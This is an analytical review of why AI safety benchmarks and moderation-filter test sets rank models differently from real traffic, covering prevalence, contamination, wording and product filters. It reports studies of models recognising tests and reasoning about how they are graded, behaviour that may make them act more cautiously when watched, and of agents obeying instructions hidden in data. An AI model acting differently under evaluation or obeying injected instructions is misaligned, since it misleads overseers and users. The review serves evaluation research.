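In both the child-safety and Llama results, the order reverses between one benchmark and another, and neither benchmark measures real traffic. At most one of the two orders can match the order in traffic for a given kind of harm. The results don't show which one, and with five models both orders could be wrong.

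### How often rankings disagree

Changing a benchmark's format can reverse the order of models, as can changing the judge or the mix of categories. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property, such as refusal or bias, the rank correlations varied widely and were often near or below zero.

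A benchmark's scoring format predicted its ranking of models better than its subject did. In a regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by a judge model) and 0.138 for sharing a subject. Desai and colleagues point out that weak correlations don't prove the benchmarks are badly made, because safety has many aspects.

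Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, tested five companies' models on five benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL tied with GPT-5.2 for first on two refusal tests, with safe rates of 92.27% on SORRY-Bench and 96.67% on StrongREJECT. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes, Qwen3-VL came last with 45%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 99%. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ resemble their rankings on a reasoning test more than those on other bias tests, so Qwen3-VL's low score may partly reflect weak reasoning.

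It may also reflect how Ma and colleagues chose the questions. They ran SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT in full, but for BBQ they used an open Qwen model to remove the easy questions and sampled 100 of the rest. Questions that are hard for one Qwen model are likely to be hard for another.

Rewriting the prompts alone can change the order. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from fourth of 14 models on the 2024 prompts to ninth on the modernised ones, with the same judge. Among the 12 models left after excluding two whose API filters blocked every prompt, 51 of 66 pairs kept their order, and the rank correlation was about 0.69. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at the top of those 12 and Mistral Large at the bottom. Most of the movement was in the middle, where six models finished within 0.06 of each other on the new prompts.

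A ranking of models can hold on new prompts if the old and new tests measure the same behaviour. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' ranking on newly generated adversarial prompts with their ranking on a combination of older tests, and found a rank correlation of −0.044. Some of the older tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests, while others measured whether its output contained harmful content, regardless of whether the model complied. When the comparison used only the refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.851.

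The results for AI agents, which use tools as well as write text, are harder to interpret. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the four rankings agreed. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages about 0.25 when four rankings are unrelated. The result was 0.10. Grok 4.20 ranked worst on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and best on AgentDojo, which tests whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read.

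Some of this disagreement may come from flaws in the tests or their scoring. On InjecAgent, which also tests hidden instructions, ten of the eleven models with complete results scored zero, so it barely ranks them. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed none of InjecAgent's hidden instructions but all of AgentDojo's. Li and colleagues interpret the AgentDojo result as a real weakness in capable models that follow every instruction, because the models kept a similar order across four of its simulated workplaces. But a scoring error that reversed the scale would produce the same consistency. If there was such an error, the study's strongest correlation, between AgentDojo and a test of rule-breaking under pressure to meet targets, should be +0.53 instead of −0.53.

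### Only developers hold the logs

No published study appears to have compared how several developers' models rank on a safety benchmark with how they rank by rate of harmful output in production. Only developers hold the logs, and as Sheahan and Carroll note, they can't share private conversations with one another. Li and colleagues report that nobody has validated benchmark results for agents against data on real incidents either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. That study is evidence about the level of harm, but it doesn't show whether the benchmarks ranked the models correctly.

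Even if every company published its harm rate, the ranking might depend more on the customers than on the models, as it did in the LMSYS data. A company whose customers mostly write code could report a low harm rate for a model that would have a high one on ChatGPT's traffic.

Models from different developers can be compared on the same WildChat conversations, though these are old. Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers check open collections of consented conversations against their private logs. If several did so, outsiders could learn whether tests on WildChat rank other companies' models as accurately as they rank OpenAI's. So far, OpenAI appears to be the only developer that has published such a check.

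## Comparing moderation filters on real user messages

Companies that run chatbots often add a moderation filter, a separate classifier that labels user messages or model answers as harmful so that the service can block them or send them to a reviewer. Buyers compare filters by benchmark scores too, but the filter that scores higher on a test set can do worse on real traffic. This is partly because about half the items in a typical test set are harmful, compared with a few percent or fewer in traffic.

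### How prevalence changes precision and F1

Recall describes only the harmful messages and the false-positive rate only the harmless ones, so neither depends on how many of each there are. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, does. If *p* is the prevalence of harmful messages,

precision = *p* × recall / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

Most comparisons rank filters by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high:

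F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Test sets for filters, like safety benchmarks, include many harmful items because a random sample would contain few. If 2% of messages were harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 harmful messages for measuring recall.

Real traffic looks more like that random sample. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared chats, reports that OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of its user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. These percentages count flagged messages, which are not the same as harmful ones, and harmful answers are even rarer.

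Suppose two filters each check 100,000 messages. Filter A has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, while filter B has 60% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate.

| | A, 50% harmful | B, 50% harmful | A, 2% harmful | B, 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 45,000 | 30,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Harmless but flagged | 2,500 | 250 | 4,900 | 490 |
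| Precision | 94.7% | 99.2% | 26.9% | 71.0% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

When 2% of messages are harmful, filter A's precision is 1,800/6,700, or 0.269, and its F1 is 2 × 0.269 × 0.9 / (0.269 + 0.9), or 0.41. A's F1 is higher than B's when more than about 7.8% of messages are harmful, and lower when fewer are.

F1 also doesn't show the trade-off between catching harmful messages and flagging harmless ones. When 2% of messages are harmful, A catches 600 more harmful messages than B but flags 4,410 more harmless ones, about seven for each extra catch. That might be acceptable for a children's service, but probably not for a general assistant that blocks every flagged message.

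*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) criticises F1 for depending on prevalence and for ignoring the harmless items that a classifier leaves alone. It recommends the average of recall and the share of harmless items left alone. This average suits a judge model used to estimate how common something is, but it is less useful for choosing a filter because it ignores prevalence. A scores 0.925 and B 0.798 at every prevalence, so the measure would never favour B. A buyer is better off with the recall and the false-positive rate, which they can combine with their own prevalence and costs.

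The precision formula was also accurate in a real test. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) ran one detector on three sets of dates to find economic announcements from movements in share-index futures, and could check every detection against the official calendar. All the detections were correct in the set where every date was a real announcement, 91% were correct where 82% of the dates were real, and 18.3% were correct where only 10.5% were real. For the third set, the formula gave a precision of 17.7%, using the detector's recall on that set, while averaging the precision on the first two sets would have given 95.5%.

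### When a near-perfect test result leaves room for mostly wrong flags

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, shows one way to report a filter's precision when harmful messages are less common than in the test set. The study tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial filter for platforms with young users, on 2,332 synthetic messages, about half of them harmful. ImproveIT Solutions, a software company, funded the work. F1 ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 in the six English categories. Tuzhykov then estimated precision conservatively at lower prevalences, using the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper limit for the false-positive rate. At 1% prevalence, these estimates ranged from 8% to 20%.

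For romance scams, the filter flagged none of the harmless messages, so its precision on the test set was 100%. But there were fewer than 120 of those messages, and zero errors on so few is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of messages were harmful, four out of five flags would be wrong. The true rate is probably lower, since Tuzhykov made most of the harmless messages deliberately hard to classify, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud. The filter flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages in the set. Finding the actual rate would require counting false flags on the platform's own traffic.

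Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled random traffic, but from the social network Bluesky rather than a chatbot. They compared Bluesky's own moderation with four general-purpose models that had Bluesky's policy in their instructions. One test used 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as breaking its rules, and the team judged 83.7% of them harmful. All five systems had an F1 of 0.91 or 0.92 on these posts, but the scores are almost uninformative because flagging every post would also give 0.91.

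On 1,000 random posts, 2.7% of which were harmful, F1 scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 had tied on the first set, but here GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and Gemini scored 0.60, mostly because 69% of GPT-5.6's flags were wrong, compared with 45% of Gemini's. Bluesky's own system made no false flags but caught only 12% of the harmful posts. Llama Guard, which Meta built specifically for moderation, scored 0.14, well below the 0.44 of the general model it derives from. The recall figures are rough because the random set contains only a couple of dozen harmful posts. The difference between GPT-5.6's recall of 0.58 and Gemini's 0.67 is only two or three posts.

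### Two versions of a Polish filter

The clearest reversal on chatbot prompts comes from *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026), which presents a family of small Polish filters for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The team trained the filters on 6,885 texts labelled by more than 1,500 volunteers. Version 1.0 of the 0.1B model (124 million parameters) flagged crime too readily, and the team raised the threshold for that category in version 1.1.

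Version 1.1 did worse than the other version on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts derived from AdvBench, of which 505 concern crime. Recall fell from 70.2% to 55.7% and F1 from 0.817 to 0.712, while precision rose slightly, from 97.7% to 98.5%. Because the set contains almost no harmless text, these scores barely reflect how well a filter avoids false alarms.

The team then ran both versions and several other filters on 3,000 random prompts that Polish users had sent to chatbots. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

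| Filter | Flagged | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Wrong flags as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.65% | 0.63% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.0 | 110 | 74 | 36 | 67.27% | 1.20% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.55% | 4.70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.62% | 9.30% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.36% | 17.17% |
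| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.82% | 16.50% |

Wróbel and colleagues call the last column the false-positive rate. Strictly, they should have divided by the number of harmless prompts alone, but there were so few harmful prompts that the difference is tiny.

Version 1.1 has better precision and about half as many false alarms, so the order did reverse on those measures. It's less clear that version 1.1 is the better filter overall, because it also caught eight fewer harmful prompts. Its F1 is higher only if fewer than about 121 of the 3,000 prompts (4%) were harmful. That total is unknown because the team labelled only prompts that at least one filter had flagged, so it couldn't calculate recall. Qwen3Guard alone flagged 581, so at most 2,419 prompts were left unlabelled, and labelling them would have shown which version had the higher F1. The team could also have used its existing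 labels to report how many of the *known* harmful prompts each version caught.

On the team's own test set of 4,590 texts, about 45% of them harmful, version 1.1 scored higher, 0.775 to 0.756, as it did for precision on real prompts. The team trained both versions on less data for that test. The test set with almost no harmless text gave the opposite order, so the reversal isn't simply a difference between test sets and real traffic.

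The comparison with the other companies' filters is also weaker because Wróbel and colleagues judged each filter by its own definition of harm. A flag from Llama Guard, for example, counted as correct only if the prompt broke Llama Guard's rules. This is fair to each filter, but the 66 prompts that Bielik Guard caught and the 66 that Qwen3Guard caught may be different prompts that break different rules. Bielik Guard also has a narrower task because it doesn't cover jailbreaks, disinformation or copyright. Even so, a filter that is wrong about nearly nine in ten of its flags by its own rules would be a nuisance in any Polish service.

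These results also come from the makers themselves, and one of the makers, Jerzy Surma, compiled Gadzi Język. To the team's credit, they published a test on which their newer version did worse.

### A rival's test of the same filters

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) presents a competing Polish filter with the same five categories and closely examines what Gadzi Język measures. A filter makes five yes-or-no decisions about each prompt, one per category. Micro F1 is the F1 score for all of those decisions pooled together, while macro F1 is the average of the five categories' F1 scores.

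They scored an imaginary filter that labels every prompt as crime and nothing else. Their test portion had 333 prompts, 322 of them about crime, and 375 correct labels in total. Since 322 of the imaginary filter's 333 flags are correct, its micro F1 is 2 × 322 / (333 + 375), or 0.910. Its macro F1 is only 0.197, because it scores zero in four of the five categories. After they tuned both real filters on the same data, Bielik Guard had a micro F1 of 0.903, just below the imaginary filter, and Baszta had 0.929. Bielik Guard had the higher macro F1, 0.782 to 0.712, but the whole set has only four vulgar prompts, so that difference could easily be chance.

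The team also found that tuning a filter on such a set can make it unusable. With thresholds fitted to Gadzi Język, Baszta flagged every harmless text in a separate, more balanced set as crime. After they refitted the thresholds on balanced data, it flagged 5.5% of harmless texts, and its micro F1 on Gadzi Język fell from 0.932 to 0.778. Górski and colleagues describe the refitted thresholds as deployable. But if 2% of messages were harmful and the false-positive rate stayed at 5.5%, only about 27% of flagged messages would be harmful, even if the filter caught every harmful one.

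Wróbel and colleagues then compared four filters on public test sets. On the Polish part of PolyGuard, where 43.7% of the prompts are harmful, the filters ranked in almost the opposite order from their ranking on user prompts.

| Filter | F1 on PolyGuard | False-positive rate on PolyGuard | Share of Gadzi Język flagged | Precision on user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 0.816 | 7.0% | 99.2% | 31.55% |
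| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.766 | 8.5% | 98.5% | 11.36% |
| Baszta | 0.562 | 35.7% | 90.6% | not tested |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 0.475 | 19.7% | 67.5% | 77.65% |

Górski and colleagues conclude that the ranking of filters on enriched test sets doesn't carry over to real traffic. They attribute this to the difference in prevalence, but that can't be the whole explanation. On PolyGuard, HerBERT-PL-Guard had a lower false-positive rate than Bielik Guard and higher recall (about 75% against 39%, judging by the published F1 scores), so it would have done better at any prevalence. On user prompts, however, Bielik Guard made far fewer false alarms. The two tests must therefore differ in what the messages say or in what counts as harmful. PolyGuard's labels follow Llama Guard's categories, which HerBERT-PL-Guard learned in training, and much of PolyGuard's Polish text is machine-translated.

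Górski and colleagues also have a product to promote, Baszta, but it came first on only one of the four public sets, and they name HerBERT-PL-Guard as the strongest system in the comparison.

### English messages and the definition of harm

In 2023, Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter and Perspective API missed most of the toxic messages in ToxicChat, a set of messages that real users sent to the chatbot Vicuna. OpenAI's filter had a precision of 84.3% but a recall of only 11.7%, for an F1 of 0.206. Perspective API had a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 2.7%, for an F1 of 0.053. The team scored the filters only on messages that people had labelled, about 13% of which are toxic, so false alarms on unlabelled messages did not count.

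The ToxicChat paper attributes the low recall to training on social media posts, where people tend to state hostile views openly, while chatbot users often phrase a toxic request as a polite question or instruction. A small language model trained on the ToxicChat dataset reached 0.721. The same model trained on any one of six older toxicity datasets reached between 0 and 0.516. Newer filters do much better than the old ones tested here.

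Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer systems, including their own Roblox Guard, in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. The table gives F1 scores on ToxicChat, the curated prompts that accompany WildGuard, and OpenAI Moderation, a labelled dataset from OpenAI's work on its own filter.

| System | WildGuard prompts | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation |
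|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 0.895 | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| BingoGuard | 0.889 | 0.757 | 0.779 |
| WildGuard | 0.889 | 0.708 | 0.721 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.881 | 0.702 | 0.821 |
| GPT-4o | 0.879 | 0.681 | 0.704 |
| NemoGuard | 0.821 | 0.595 | 0.770 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.701 | 0.509 | 0.794 |

The curated prompts rank the seven systems in the same order as the real messages in ToxicChat, apart from one tie, so a curated set can evidently rank filters well. But the correlation between the rankings on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation is −0.43. Roblox Guard is first on one and last on the other, and Llama Guard 3 is last on one and second on the other. With seven systems, this could be chance, but differences in what counts as harmful in each set probably contribute. For example, attempts to jailbreak the chatbot count as toxic in ToxicChat.

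Changing only the definition of harm can change a filter's score a lot. *FlexGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% when the test switched from a strict definition to a loose one. The prevalence effect probably explains some of that drop, since a looser definition labels fewer prompts as harmful.

A company's benchmark can favor its own definitions even more strongly. On RobloxGuard-Eval, which Roblox wrote around its platform rules, Roblox Guard scored 0.796, while the other six systems scored between 0.035 and 0.663. The rules cover things like soliciting donations and directing users to other platforms, which general-purpose filters would not normally need to flag. When Nandwana and colleagues retrained Roblox Guard without the synthetic examples they had generated from those rules, its score dropped to 0.203. The benchmark is useful to Roblox, which needs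 a filter for its own policy, but it doesn't show which filter another company should buy.

### Failures that reached the news

Filters can also be tested on conversations that went wrong in public. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at Giskard, a company that tests AI applications, reviewed more than 700 incidents for *RealHarm* (2025) and kept 68 conversations with credible evidence of what the chatbot had said. They wrote a corrected version of each, with the chatbot behaving well, and ran ten moderation systems on all 136 conversations.

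OpenAI's filter flagged 8 of the 68 harmful conversations and Perspective API flagged 7, both with no false alarms. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety flagged 33, with one false alarm. LLM Guard, an open-source collection of detectors, flagged 52, but also flagged 35 of the 68 harmless corrected versions. The published table lists its false-positive rate as 40%, which is the share of its flags that were wrong. It flagged 51% of the harmless conversations.

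The ranking here would also reverse if harmful conversations were rarer. On this half-harmful set, LLM Guard's F1 is 0.67 and that of OpenAI's filter is 0.21. If 2% of conversations were harmful, LLM Guard's F1 would fall to about 0.06. OpenAI's filter would still score 0.21 if it made no false alarms, and about 0.07 if its false-positive rate were 4.3%, the highest rate that is plausible given zero false alarms in 68 harmless cases. Neither would be much use, because LLM Guard would send reviewers mostly false alarms and OpenAI's filter would miss nearly nine in ten failures.

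Many of the misses were problems the filters were not equipped to detect, rather than errors on the harms they look for. More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, which a filter can't recognise without access to the facts. Others broke a company's own rules, for example when a chatbot promised a customer something it had no authority to offer. Some became a problem only over several turns, which most of the filters could not follow. General-purpose models did much better, and GPT-4o flagged 61 of the 68 conversations and 5 of the corrected ones. However, Le Jeune and colleagues gave these models RealHarm's own list of hazards, while the commercial filters used their own categories.

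The incidents also make filters look worse than they are in everyday use. Blocked conversations rarely make the news, so the collection consists mainly of failures that got past whatever protection was in place. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating it as a quantitative benchmark, given its size and reliance on public reports. The collection is better evidence of which kinds of harm a filter doesn't cover than of how often the filter would fail.

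## Why a model can look safer, or less safe, on a benchmark than in use

Reweighting can correct a benchmark that has the wrong mix of requests. It doesn't help if the test prompts differ from real requests of the same kind, or if the model behaves differently during a test. Challenging Prompts has the first problem, because OpenAI chose prompts on which older models had failed. The wording of the prompts, their publication, the model's ability to recognise a test and the filters around it can also shift a score. Most of these make a model look safer than it is, but one study of a mental-health chatbot reported far higher failure rates in tests than in use.

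### Wording that plainly signals harm

People who want help with a crime have good reason not to say so. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found that many make a harmful purpose obvious. Some, such as "steal", sound bad in almost any request. Others, such as "without getting caught", combine ordinary words into an incriminating phrase. Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely write like this, so the two benchmarks largely test whether a model reacts to alarming words. Models that refuse nearly all of these prompts refuse far fewer requests with the same aim when the alarming words are absent.

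The repeated phrases also produce many near-copies. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a close match elsewhere in the set, compared with just over 6% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. HarmBench is less repetitive, with close matches for 16% of its prompts, compared with 3.5% in a maths sample of the same size.

Near-duplicate prompts make a benchmark result with no harmful answers look stronger than it is. If AdvBench's 520 prompts hold only as much information as 100 independent ones, a model that gave no harmful answers could still fail on up to 3% of such prompts, rather than the 0.6% limit that 520 independent prompts would give.

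Golchin and Wetter did not compare the benchmarks with chat logs, so their analysis doesn't show how often real users write bluntly. They judge realism against a skilled attacker who hides a harmful aim, but many harmful requests in real traffic probably come from people who don't try to hide theirs. The ToxicChat team did find that chatbot users often phrase toxic requests as polite questions, which supports the criticism. Golchin and Wetter both work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models, so they have some interest in finding fault with free datasets.

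A tester can check whether a model's benchmark score is affected by obvious warning words by scoring the prompts that contain them separately from those that don't. If the model fails mostly on prompts without warning words, its overall score depends heavily on how many of each kind the designers included.

### Published prompts and new ones

Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in the training data of later models and filters, which may inflate their scores. This is called contamination. To look for signs of it, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten moderation filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B classified 64.8% of the public prompts correctly but only 24.1% of the new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter on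 the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Part of this drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that rarely flags anything is therefore right about many prompts in the public set but few in the new one. Young's published totals give only an estimated range for how many harmful prompts each filter caught in each set, because Young doesn't report how the filters handled the ten harmless new prompts.

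| Filter | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop disappears because the model missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in both sets. Nemotron's drop shrinks from 41 points to between 22 and 31. Qwen3Guard's drop remains above 50 points, so the mix of prompts can't explain it.

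Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, so Young concluded that it generalises best. But it classified only 66% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 91% for Qwen3Guard, and a filter that readily flags prompts as harmful will do well on a set where 93% of the prompts are harmful.

Qwen3Guard's score may have dropped because of contamination or because the new prompts were harder. Young wrote many of them as plausible business or research requests, a style meant to get past filters. Even the best filter caught only a quarter of the prompts with a corporate framing. Contamination would explain why Qwen3Guard's score dropped so much more than the others, but a filter that already misses most harmful prompts can't drop much further. Young accepts that the results can't prove contamination.

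*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlaps with public data, but an F1 of 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen. *GuardNet*, which presents a rival detector, interprets this as evidence of memorisation. However, protectai-v2 is built to detect prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions, while the 200 prompts are mostly plain requests, half of them harmful. It may have scored zero because it was not built to detect harmful requests.

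A tester needs new prompts in the same style as the old ones to separate contamination from difficulty. *AIR-BENCH Live* came closer to this with chat models by rewriting old prompts for the same kinds of harm. Scores fell only slightly on average, but the rewriting also changed the difficulty, since half of the new prompts open with an appeal to authority. DeepSeek V3.2's much larger drop could therefore reflect familiarity with the old prompts or weakness against that tactic.

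### When a model can recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be with a real user. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on several traditional tests, then gave each full transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. The second copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Most of the test runs were recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations mislabelled as tests involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

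The tests covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding and maths, but did not include a benchmark of harmful requests. The blunt prompts in AdvBench may be just as easy to recognise. Those in Challenging Prompts may be harder to recognise, because they come from real conversations.

The detector also had an easier task than the model being tested, since it had the whole transcript and a direct question. GPT-5.2's reasoning during the tests mentioned being evaluated much less often, in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on the two groups of alignment tests. In production, the figure was 0.018%. The model more often reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it, which Williams and colleagues call metagaming. This happened in 62% to 76% of the alignment runs and 0.12% of production conversations.

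None of this shows that GPT-5.2 would have behaved worse if it had not recognised the tests. Williams and colleagues used a monitor to read the model's reasoning and judge whether thoughts about being tested affected its decisions, and it flagged such effects more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But the monitor only interpreted what the model wrote, and the study didn't compare the model's behaviour with and without those thoughts.

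According to the literature review in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), models that mention a test in their reasoning tend to refuse more and get higher safety scores. The prompts might explain this, since a strange and obviously harmful request could cause both suspicion and refusal. But the review also cites experiments in which altering models' internal representation of being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests. This is evidence that the representation affects compliance, but it doesn't show how large the effect is on an ordinary benchmark.

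Recognising a test might also make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that the responses of Qwen3-32B, an open model, to harmful prompts depended on the kind of test it took a prompt to be. It was more likely to comply when it took the prompt to be a test of instruction-following. The paper treats the link between test recognition and refusal as a correlation that varies from prompt to prompt.

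A developer can check whether its benchmark is recognisable by mixing benchmark transcripts with production conversations and asking a fresh copy of the model to sort them. It can also run each prompt many times and compare the answers that mention a test with those that don't. Using the same prompt means that differences between prompts can't explain the result, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Replaying production conversations makes the model less likely to recognise a test in the first place. In the replays by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their production rates.

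### Filters around the model

A benchmark may test a model with all, some or none of the filters and instructions used with it in a product, so two scores for the same model can measure different systems.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores of 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live* only because filters blocked the prompts before the models ran, so the scores don't show how either model would have answered. On Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI runs without such filters, GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 20.0% of the gore prompts. The two benchmarks use different prompts and judges, but a model whose perfect score depends on a filter could behave quite differently where the filter is weaker or absent.

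*AIR-BENCH Live* doesn't report how many harmless requests the same filters would have blocked. The filters may block too much, since they stopped every request for advice in heavily regulated industries, a category where none of the other 12 models scored above 0.56 and three scored zero. A filter that stopped every message would also get a perfect score, so a tester should send harmless requests through the same API and report how many get an answer.

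A test through an API can also make a product look less protective than it is. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared four models through raw APIs and consumer interfaces. One protective behaviour, which the paper calls safety confirmation, never appeared in thirty API responses, but every model showed it in at least one consumer interface. With only thirty responses, a behaviour that occurs 10% of the time would be missed entirely about 4% of the time. The GPT responses also came from a task-oriented version of ChatGPT instead of the standard chat, so the effect of the interface can't be fully separated from the effect of that choice.

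The remedy is mostly better reporting. Testers should publish each score with a description of the exact system tested, and count blocked prompts separately from refusals written by the model. To forecast harm in use, they should test the model with the same filters that users will have.

### A chatbot that did worse in tests than in use

Benchmark scores can also make a product look less safe than it is. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, failed between 0.4% and 11.27% of prompts about suicide and self-injury, depending on the test set. In 20,000 real conversations, a judge model flagged about 800 as possibly involving such a risk. In three of the flagged conversations (0.38%), the user was at risk but received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. All three involved self-injury without suicidal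 intent.

Those percentages measure different things. The 11.27% is the share of Ash's responses that were direct when it was asked 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. It is not really a failure rate, and Stamatis and colleagues say that directness is not a safety measure. Of the 338 direct answers, 293 were to four requests for help, such as what to do about a suicidal friend. Ash gave one direct answer in 600 attempts at the six questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous.

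The 0.4% comes from another set, in which 4 of 1,000 answers to ten prompts about self-harm and suicide were harmful. When the testers followed up by claiming the request was for a presentation, Ash's harmful share rose to 10%, close to the 10.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. This one follow-up message changed the result by more than the difference between the test and the real conversations.

The rate in real use depends on what the three failures are divided by.

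| Conversations counted | Number | Share with no crisis resources |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the judge model | 800 | 0.38% |
| At-risk conversations that Ash's classifier had missed, as confirmed by clinicians | 80 | 3.75% |

A test set consists almost entirely of risky prompts, so the fairest comparison would be with all the real conversations in which someone was at risk. In the study, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automatic labels and found a risk in six, or 1%. That suggests someone was at risk in about 200 of the 20,000 conversations, though with so few cases the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. Three failures in 200 would be 1.5%, which is within the range of the test results.

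Even then, the test sets would measure what the model wrote, while the audit of real conversations would measure whether the user received crisis resources. A reply could include a helpline number and still contain harmful advice.

The test sets and the audit also covered different systems. The team ran the test sets on Ash's language model alone. In use, a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources even if the model doesn't mention any. The audit results include this safeguard, which the tests left out. This probably explains part of the gap, but the team didn't test the full product on the same prompts, so we can't tell how much.

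The clinicians found no missed cases in the 600 random conversations. Using the rule of three (3 divided by the sample size), Stamatis and colleagues estimated that Ash misses a risk in at most 0.50% of all conversations (95% upper bound). This bound is useful because it doesn't depend on the judge model flagging the right conversations. But it covers all conversations, and most involve no risk. For the six at-risk conversations, finding no misses is consistent with a miss rate as high as 39%. A tighter limit would require many more at-risk conversations.

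The count of three failures may also be too low. For the first 10,000 conversations, clinicians reviewed any that the judge had flagged in at least one of four runs and the classifier had missed. This produced more false alarms than they could handle, so they raised the threshold to three runs for the second 10,000. The Ash users in the study had agreed to share their data for research, and they may differ from those who declined.

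Ash was the only product the team followed in use. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and three models from other companies only through their APIs, without the products' own safeguards, so we can't tell from the study whether those models also do better with real users. Their judge marked 29% of GPT-5.2's answers to the ten self-harm prompts as harmful, while Williams and colleagues measured 5.0 per 100,000 in ChatGPT. Most of that gap must come from how rarely users raise the subject, though the two studies also used different standards.

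Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth has received research funding from the company. The researchers say they can't release the conversations for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check the labels. To their credit, they acknowledge that directness is not a safety measure, which weakens their headline comparison.

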